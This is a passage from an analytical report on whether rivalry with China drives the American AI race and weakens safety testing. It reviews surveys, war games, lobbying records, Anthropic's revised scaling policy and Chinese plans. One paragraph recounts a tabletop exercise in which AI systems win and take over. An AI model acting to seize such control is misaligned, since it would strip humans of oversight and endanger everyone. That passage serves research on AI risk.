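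The models are also limited in their choice of players. Katzke and Futerman, like Roussel and colleagues, treat a state as one player with one set of preferences, even though its officials and companies may disagree. Gan models firms without a government, as do Fudenberg and Koh. None of these models includes a government whose fear of a foreign rival changes how a company at home tests its products, which the claim about tension between the United States and China requires.

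Gan's three laboratories race without any foreign rival. In Armstrong's model, when capabilities are public and the range and enmity are both 1, adding a third team from any country raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 75 percent. American companies could therefore be rushing because of each other. Finding out whether fear of China makes them rush more requires comparing how people behave with and without a foreign rival, all else equal.

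## War games and survey experiments

A survey experiment is the simplest form of this comparison. Researchers randomly give people different texts to read, then ask everyone the same questions. Because chance decides who reads what, the groups should be alike in other respects, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the texts. A war game puts people in charge of a country or a company during an imagined crisis and records what they do. That is closer to a real decision than answering survey questions, but if every group faces the same foreign rival, the game cannot show what they would have done without a rival.

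Few recent experiments have tested how mentioning China changes people's views of AI rules. In most of the relevant surveys from 2025 and 2026, everyone answered the same question, so the results show what people think but not what would change their minds.

### An experiment from 2018

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter by the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes an experiment within a 2018 survey of the American public. Every respondent read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. One group read nothing else. Three other groups also read a short news article with one of these messages:

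- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should serve all people. The article quoted Stephen Hawking.

Respondents then considered two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

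On average, Americans weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people's views on one barely predicted their views on the other.

The articles mostly made little difference. Only the one that quoted Musk stood out, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent, though the chapter does not give the scale. It had no comparable effect on support for cooperation. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, so even if no article had any effect, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5 percent test of significance. The experiment is worth repeating for that reason, and because the Hawking article gave much the same warning but had little effect.

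The experiment measured the effect of an extra argument on people who already had the race in mind, because even the group that read no article had just read about an arms race with China. It therefore doesn't show how the race itself affects opinions, or that telling Americans to stay ahead of China doesn't make them want to race. It also asked about weapons, which is a different question from how long a company should test a model before release.

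Zhang and Dafoe also randomly assigned respondents to rate either American or Chinese AI research. Forty-six percent rated American research above average or best in the world, and 52 percent said the same of Chinese research. Zhang and Dafoe warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans which country was more advanced in AI, and about three times as many chose China as chose the United States.

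### Polls that mention China

Opponents of regulation often argue that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might cost America its lead. This is good evidence that the argument is not decisive for most voters. It may still reduce support for regulation, because support might have been higher if the question had not mentioned China.

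America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, came closer to measuring the effect. It asked people which AI policies they preferred, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and asked again. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent, still a minority. But people who see the same question before and after a warning can guess what the pollster is looking for. To show how much of the change came from the warning, the poll would have needed a second group that answered twice without seeing it.

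Fear of China can also lead people to want an international agreement on AI rather than speed. In August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested arguments for and against AI safety measures. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. But most of these men supported a binding international agreement, according to Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). People would give that answer if they saw the race as a trust dilemma. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, however, 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an agreement limiting AI.

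Voters may also want to use an American lead for safety. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious approach to AI, asked whether the United States should use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions and testing on every country, or build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. TIME reported that 50 percent chose the restrictions and 23 percent chose speed. The first option offered both safety and American dominance, so respondents faced less of a trade-off than in Change Research's question.

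Small differences in wording can make the public look much more or less worried. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 72 percent answered 6 or higher (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*). In June 2026, only 43 percent told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important. Opinion may have changed in between, but the wording may also explain some of the gap, because someone who answers 6 out of 10 might not call US leadership "very important".

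Researchers already have the tools for a better test. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) checked whether the preferences of 1,007 likely voters held when the wording changed, and found majority support for safety measures over either a ban or no rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate imaginary packages of rules whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters. Across seven countries, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. If one feature were whether China had accepted the same rules, such an experiment could measure how much Chinese participation matters to voters.

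### Chinese respondents

Researchers can also survey people in China, at least about general attitudes. In April 2024, *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024) polled 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 60.7 percent believed that AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of the possible causes of extinction they were given, so extinction was not their main concern about AI. Few of them make policy yet, and some may have been careful about what they told a pollster.

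*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed a broader sample of 9,000 people in nine countries, including 1,000 in China. The January 2026 survey covered military uses of AI, how hawkish respondents were, and how much they trusted the major powers.

Neither result shows how Chinese opinion changes when people hear about an American threat. Zhang and Dafoe said in 2019 that they planned to survey Chinese respondents on cooperation. Repeating their American experiment in China would be especially useful, because in Armstrong's model the leading side's caution depends on how much the trailing side minds losing. Public opinion would still be only a rough guide to how much the Chinese leadership minds losing.

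### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI. Its designers started in 2018 with free-form role play and gave it a structure in 2019. Four teams usually play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Google and Baidu. In 2024 the developers published what they had learned from 43 games over four years.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) summarises the patterns seen in the game. Technology companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system, much as Katzke and Futerman expect of real states. The game's developers concluded that international cooperation was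 crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

The companies' behaviour suggests that commercial rivalry can produce a race without much help from governments. But the games were about an AI race from the start, and the evidence comes from the organisers' experience of running them. No other groups played a version without Chinese teams for comparison, so the games cannot show how much the foreign rival added to the race.

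A war game's results also depend on who decides what happens after a move. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. He may have been right, but the link between export controls and war came from him, not from a decision by anyone playing China.

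Even when a team plays China, what its moves can show depends on who is on it. Moves by Americans or Europeans with no training on China show what such people expect China to do, which is still useful because Washington acts on similar expectations. To learn how Beijing might behave, you would want players who know which officials would take part in the decision and what each could gain or lose. Even those players' moves would be only informed guesses about what the Chinese government would do. TIME's description of the Paris group does not identify anyone as a China specialist.

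### An American committee and a Chinese moonshot

RAND, an American research organisation, has run a newer series of games about AGI. By the time Rich Girven described it, policymakers, researchers and people from industry had played 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios. The sessions totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session.

RAND explains that the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. No team plays China, which is part of the scenario and so cannot surprise the players by responding to their moves.

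RAND ran a scenario called Two Moonshots six times. In it, the committee learns from US intelligence that China is starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, then hears that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and wants government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Players also discussed giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

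The players disagreed about China, although they had all received the same news. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China.

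This is some of the best evidence for the middle step of the causal chain, in which beliefs lead to haste. It also suggests that the effect of news about a Chinese programme depends on what people already think about AI. But Predd and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, so a player who already wanted to race may have believed in a lasting advantage because it was convenient.

RAND could test how the Chinese programme affects players' recommendations with a small change to the scenario. Half the groups would hear only about the American company, and the other half would hear about the Chinese programme as well. If the second half recommended more speed or fewer checks, the difference would come from hearing about the Chinese programme. But each session has only about 13 players, and they influence each other, so RAND would need many sessions to detect anything but a large effect.

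Organisers can also change the outcome by deciding in advance what China is like. In a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters whose scenario Gan used, the United States had a competent government that was very worried about AI. That government led an international pause, and humans won easily. In another session, China had the competent, worried government, and the other players mostly acted as they expected their real counterparts to act. The AIs won easily, and one player noted that China had much less leverage than the United States. Two sessions prove little, but they suggest that a game's outcome may depend on which country the organisers make cautious.

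### Answers, moves and decisions

People face no consequences for their answers to a poll. A voter can support strict rules without losing a contract, and can support both military investment and cooperation without deciding whether the two are compatible. In April 2026, most voters in Change Research's poll preferred strict rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China. In May, Trump called off a much milder measure and said he was protecting that lead.

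A move in a game has more consequences than a survey answer because other people react to it, sometimes within minutes. Players have to choose between things they want and defend the choice to their team. But nobody loses an election or a fortune afterwards, and some players will try a drastic move just to see what happens. The two-hour format also leaves out most of the slow work of government, in which agencies object, lawyers rewrite proposals and companies lobby.

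Experienced officials can make a game more realistic because they know which options a president would take seriously. But they can argue only with the people the organisers have invited. RAND's players sit on a committee of senior officials. Trump postponed his order after hearing from a former adviser and, by some accounts, the heads of two technology companies, none of whom would have been on that committee.

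## American documents: how the race with China entered US policy

When Trump called off his order in May 2026, he used an argument that American companies and officials had been making for about eight years. Their reports, advertisements and submissions show what they wanted from government and how they used China to justify it. These documents are weaker evidence of what the writers believed, because people lobbying a government pick the reasons most likely to persuade it.

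### From Facebook's defence to export controls

The argument spread after July 2017, when China published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation of lobbying, describes Mark Zuckerberg using the argument in the Senate in 2018. Senators had called him in over the misuse of Facebook users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. He warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

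In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal panel chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal money for research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. The government adopted much of this. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and the government introduced the chip controls in October 2022.

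Companies helped bring the race into policy through those controls, but so did officials who were worried about AI itself and had no chips or models to sell. According to Transformer, one of the officials who shaped the controls, Jason Matheny, had worked on the commission and had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how officials who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry mainly about China, and about what it might do if it reached AGI first.

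### One premise, opposite measures

Since 2024 the argument has served many purposes:

| Date | Who | Claim | Measure | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, through the website stopsb1047.com | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Against a California bill that required safety tests | Transformer |
| November 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | America should be "racing to and acquiring" AGI | For a programme like the Manhattan Project | Rendall and colleagues |
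| January 2025 | Scale AI, a data company, in a full-page newspaper advertisement | "America Must Win the AI War" | For the company's own five-point plan | Transformer |
| July 2025 | The White House, in its AI Action Plan | America "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI" | For fewer rules, faster building and more military use of AI | Transformer |
| 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | The real threat is "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard" | Against sharing control of AI rules | Transformer |
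| September 2026 | Trump | "We are leading China, and all others" | Against a slowdown | Rendall and colleagues |

OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the Action Plan used the argument most freely. In it, the company warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and mentioned China more than 30 times, at least once for every policy it proposed. The proposals included faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by government and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI would presumably have wanted the looser copyright rules even without competition from China.

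People who agree that America must beat China can still want opposite policies on chips. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that America stays ahead. Nvidia, which sells them, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks agreed with Nvidia while he advised Trump, and defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Each company's position suits its business, since export controls limit Nvidia's sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make either of them wrong.

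### A "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies, and he made the case more fully in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The paper argues that the idea of the United States and China racing for a decisive and lasting advantage is largely a story told by American companies, investors and officials. China's main plan for AI, for instance, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. He thinks the story is dangerous because it could come true if Beijing sees Washington racing for dominance and decides it has to race too.

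The Transformer investigation's strongest evidence for this was first reported by the New Yorker. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman's claim was about a specific programme that intelligence officers could look for, whereas most claims about the race are predictions or slogans.

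The investigation does not provide independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, because it draws on a paper he wrote with the investigation's author and Transformer's editor. It lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. A publication would normally have reason to avoid criticizing its main funder, so the disclosure makes the article a little more credible on this point.

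Lobbying records can show who spread a claim, but a claim may still be true even if the people spreading it profit from it. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts part of the theory behind the race. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep and extend its advantage indefinitely. He disputes the claim that China is already racing for that advantage. Researchers can check this claim against Chinese documents, and the answer could change from year to year.

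Timing can also help show whether people believe the reasons they give. Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 model showed Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's order on AI, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1, so the model can hardly have been his reason, though general worry about China could have been.

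Chhabra (2025), a former Biden official who now works for Anthropic, testified to the Senate that the company had stopped serving any firm majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever the firm operates. This presumably lost Anthropic some customers, which also suggests that its worry about China is sincere. But the policy may have made Anthropic's models harder to copy as well, so it is not clear evidence of sincerity.

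### The case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible".
2. AGI could then do AI research itself, and superintelligence would follow quickly.
3. Superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage that even nuclear weapons could not offset.
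4. If progress is that fast, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because it could separate human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.
5. The Chinese Communist Party will eventually "[wake] up to AGI", and China has what it needs to put up a serious fight.
6. The democracies should therefore build enormous amounts of compute and energy capacity, and reach superintelligence first.

Aschenbrenner also wants an agreement with China, but only after it is clear that the United States will win the race. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept common safety rules and limits on who may build such systems. He thinks Beijing will sign only once it knows it has lost, so he sees the US lead as a way to get cooperation on safety.

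This answers one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's points. If China could start racing late and still be dangerous, it matters less that it isn't racing today. But Beijing would have to wait quietly while its defeat became certain. Aschenbrenner mentions the risk of a last-ditch attack on Western projects, which is also Katzke and Futerman's main reason for thinking that a race would end badly. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He profits if people act on his advice, though he may also have invested because he believed it.

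American officials have some evidence that China is at least trying to catch up. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry replied that the charge is groundless and that many AI companies use the technique, according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Even if the charge is true, it shows companies copying the leader, and a government that wanted to reach superintelligence first would have to do more than copy.

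Officials do not agree on how close China is. In clips played during a Brookings discussion of the race, Trump says that America is ahead "by a lot" and Bessent that the Chinese "are trailing substantially". R. David Edelman, one of the guests, says estimates of the lead range from three to 18 months. If Trump and Bessent are right, the United States has time for a few weeks of testing. The argument against testing is stronger if the lead is short, but both men publicly describe it as large.

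### What safety rules cost the lead

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the argument against testing the "Regulation Sacrifice". He defines it as the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Few officials would put it that strongly, but he quotes Vice President JD Vance warning in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. He thinks the view depends on three assumptions:

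- A lead lasts. Abiri says it doesn't, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in 13 months.
- Rules slow companies down. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD.
- Deregulation makes the country safer. He expects it to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then to put biological weapons within reach of more people, and in the long run to leave developers with AGI that they cannot control.

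The first point is weaker than it looks, because if rivals copy everything within months, a country has to keep advancing to hold any lead and would lose it sooner by slowing down. Abiri can still answer that such a brief lead isn't worth much. His second point relies heavily on evidence from environmental regulation, where companies had years to adapt.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that America should want to win and tries to work out how far safety rules would set it back. He starts with America's tenfold advantage in compute, which he considers worth one to two years. The rules he has in mind are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

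Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do such tests on budgets that he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same. Training a next-generation model might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent to the cost. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1 percent. Outside audits and location tracking for chips might add another 1 percent. With all these costs, America could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of 10 times.

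If a tenfold compute advantage gives America a lead of one to two years, and each doubling of compute adds equally to that lead, the drop from 10 to 9.8 shortens it by three to six days. Rules that doubled the cost of training would shorten it by three and a half to seven months.

Alexander compares this with chip policy, using projections for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if no chips were smuggled, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed large chip sales. Yet Sacks, who opposed safety rules because of China, also worked to loosen the chip controls. Alexander takes this as a sign that the race does not drive opposition to safety rules. Sacks would answer that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, but Alexander thinks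 past events have disproved this.

Some safety rules might even help the United States compete. Rules that protect models from theft also keep out Chinese spies, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. Alexander is more worried about laws like Colorado's, which requires schools, hospitals and small businesses to assess AI systems for discrimination every year. Such laws slow the use of AI, where he expects China to compete hardest.

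His calculation works for financial costs but not for delays, because a 90-day review takes 90 days however large the training budget is. Ninety days is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead he assumes, or the whole lead if Edelman's lowest estimate is right. But a laboratory can keep training its next model during the review, so the delay would mostly reduce its sales and would shorten the country's research lead by less than 90 days.

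Alexander thinks America's advantage is large, while Abiri thinks any lead disappears quickly. The case for dropping safety rules is weak either way, because a large lead would survive the delay they cause and a brief one isn't worth the risk. The case is harder to dismiss in Aschenbrenner's scenario, where a lead of a few months becomes permanent. A delay of a few days would still rarely matter, but a delay of months could. Losing control of the technology would also be most dangerous in that scenario.

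### Rules that changed because of China

The order that Trump postponed in May 2026 and then weakened is the clearest example of the China argument affecting a safety measure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters said that America would otherwise lose the race, but the ban never became law. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the safety-testing bill in 2024. The campaign against the bill had invoked China on its website, but it is unclear whether that argument influenced his decision.

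### Anthropic's pause pledge

The best-known change by a company came in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, treat this as a commitment to pause. The commitment applied whatever other companies did.

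Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it with a list of measures Anthropic will take regardless of what others do and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. The company attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet.

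So a rival was the reason, but the policy never mentions China. It refers to "competitors" and "other AI developers" without giving their nationality. It mentions foreign governments as possible backers of people who steal or misuse models. Only one sentence is about countries undercutting each other, and it recommends that they harmonise regulation "to avoid a race to the bottom".

Most of the competitors Anthropic had in mind were probably American. In 2025 Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. The new policy therefore fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's picture of a race among American companies better than it fits a race between states.

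Even so, whether the remaining promises apply could depend on a Chinese company. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can show that the risk is contained, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay if its safety measures are weaker than its competitors', provided that every competitor with such a model has strong ones. One Chinese laboratory near the frontier with weak safety measures could keep both promises from applying, even if every American company had agreed to stop.

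China may also have contributed through American politics. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. It complains that policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth". If fear of China caused much of that shift, it indirectly helped to weaken the pledge by making government less likely to impose the same rules on everyone. Anthropic does not say this in the announcement, and American companies' dislike of regulation could have had the same effect.

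Anthropic later softened the change. Since April 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has stated that the company may also pause in other circumstances, and this statement was still there in July. The new wording, that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", is much weaker than the old pledge.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom on safety. China comes into his reasons for building AI at all, since refusing to build it "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". His proposal has three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

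1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because companies may not legally be allowed to coordinate on their own.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

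Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. He also insists that China must not overtake the democracies in the meantime, and wants their lead to be "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). To that end, he asks Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China and to act against smuggling and unauthorised distillation. He also wants to limit Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

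Amodei has long feared a race and supported export controls. When ChinaTalk asked how he could do both, he said that "the two things aren't really opposed" and that he worried about the two countries being equally matched. In his 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he called the controls "even more existentially important" after DeepSeek's success. Armstrong's model supports him on the value of a lead, as long as the controls don't increase enmity faster than they widen that lead.

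Amodei's plan depends on how large the democracies' lead over China is. If slowing down cost them a year or two of that lead, 18 months might just be enough, but three months clearly would not. With a short lead, the plan works only if the chip limits slow China by about as much, or if China agrees to slow down too. Amodei accepts that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", but the chip limits make that cooperation harder to get. In KNBA's report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would even look like to Beijing while Washington restricts its access to compute.

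Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. He and Amodei agree that China must not win, but NDTV points out that Trump is more lenient on chips, since he has been open to selling Nvidia's H200 to China.

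## Chinese documents: what officials, companies and scientists aim for

Trump and Amodei both assume that China is trying to win, which could mean building superintelligence first or getting more use out of AI than anyone else. Chinese government documents are mostly about using AI. In them, the government tells officials to spread AI through the economy and to stop relying on American technology. A few Chinese companies say they want to build AGI or something more capable. Military writers worry about falling behind the United States, and some well-connected scientists worry about losing control of AI.

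### What the plans order

A primary objective of the national plan of July 2017 was to integrate AI with "the economy, society and national defense", according to *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University. One of the plan's six main tasks was to combine military and civilian work on AI. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Ó hÉigeartaigh points out.

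In August 2025 the government issued its "AI Plus" opinions. The name sounds mild, but opinions are a normal way for China's cabinet to instruct the officials below it. The State Council (2025) sent these to every provincial government and ministry, with targets for three dates:

- By 2027, smart devices and AI agents should have a "penetration rate" above 70 percent.
- By 2030, the rate should be above 90 percent, and AI should be a major source of economic growth.
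- By 2035, China should have become an "intelligent economy and smart society".

Graylin seems to have had these figures in mind, but he spoke of 70 percent of industry and allowed several more years. The smart devices in the opinions include phones, cars and household appliances, so new phone sales alone could bring China closer to 70 percent.

Most of the other instructions are also about using AI, including in farm drones and virtual teachers. But the opinions also support very large computing clusters and new model designs, which would help a laboratory that wanted to build AGI, whether or not the State Council intended that.

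The opinions instruct officials, but they mostly "encourage" and "support" companies. Ministries then write their own plans. The *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, cites the opinions as part of its basis. The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, also translated by CSET, promises to select 1,000 benchmark companies.

### The first mention of AGI

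In March 2026, China's legislature adopted a new five-year plan, the main guide to policy until 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

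This weakens Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument a little, but the plan only says that China should explore paths towards AGI. Its language is much stronger on chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other technologies, where it calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) describes these measures as support for China's bid to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields, which is looser than the plan's wording. Anyone who took the measures for a crash programme to build AGI would misread the plan's priorities.

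A month later, Kyle Chan told a committee of Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI to boost a wide range of industries and services (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Johanna Costigan, who writes about Chinese technology, is slightly more cautious in the DigiChina collection. She calls the signals on AGI "tellingly sparse" but finds it about as telling that there are any.

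The effect of American pressure is easiest to see in China's drive for self-reliance. Chan thinks two waves of US controls, under Trump and then Biden, led Beijing to prioritise making its own chips. The previous five-year plan predates the second wave, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society finds the new one much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks. This is what the security dilemma predicts, but it is evidence of haste in making chips, not of carelessness with models. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at Trivium, thinks the controls are also pushing China to get more out of the computers it already has, for instance by sending work to underused data centres.

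Chan also gives a reason not to take the documents entirely at face value. He thinks Chinese AI concentrates on efficiency and use partly because companies lack compute and capital. If so, the plans reflect China's constraints as well as its goals, and with plenty of chips China might aim for something else.

The plan is competitive. Chorzempa notes its military metaphors and its reference to "fierce international competition", and finds it strikingly similar to Trump's AI Action Plan in its aim to accelerate nearly everything. A Chinese official who wants to beat America at using AI in factories is in a race between states, but a different one from the race Aschenbrenner describes.

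Xi sounds gentler when he speaks to foreigners. In *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025), he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair", and promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In Shenzhen a year later, he called for deeper cooperation on AI, according to AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. He also warned that "closing doors leaves one behind", according to the official text, *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific*. Washington had tightened its chip curbs two days before the Shenzhen speech. In these speeches, Xi tells other governments what China would like from them, without giving Chinese officials any orders.

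### Companies with larger goals

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a three-stage roadmap to superintelligence at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. He said that AGI was certain to come and would be only a starting point. In the first stage, AI learns from humans. In the second, which he thought had already begun, it assists them by acting on its own. In the third, it improves itself and surpasses them. This resembles Aschenbrenner's path from AGI to superintelligence, except that Aschenbrenner's ends in a lasting military advantage.

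DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told Chinese journalists that his company aims to build AGI and that Chinese AI cannot follow others forever. He has also said that the company's problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not money.

It is uncertain how much the companies' talk about AGI shows about their aims, for the same reasons as with American companies. Alibaba sells cloud computing and plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan. Talk of a path to superintelligence helps justify that investment to shareholders. DeepSeek competes for researchers, many of whom would rather work on AGI than on business software. Chan acknowledges that both companies talk about AGI but thinks the Chinese industry as a whole cares more about efficiency, adoption and robots.

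The government does not seem to mind their ambitions. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of releasing R1 (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, notes that the new five-year plan gives leading companies "greater autonomy" to choose their technical routes in state-funded projects. A Chinese laboratory could therefore pursue superintelligence under a national plan that is mostly about factories and hospitals. If it got close, the United States would face a serious Chinese competitor even though Beijing had never decided to race.

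### Military writers and the American example

The Lancaster study is the best evidence on how American progress affects Chinese military thinking. It covers all 140 articles in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. They were published between 1988 and 2022 and total more than 800,000 characters. Most of the writers are officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics. The study combines a review of each article with software analysis that counts words and finds the ones that occur together.

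Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. The first one, in 1988, already used American progress with computer aids for commanders to argue that China should feel "some sense of urgency". Few others followed until 2015. Then interest grew quickly, after three events:

- In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which aimed to keep America's military edge through new technology.
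- In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Se-dol at the board game Go.
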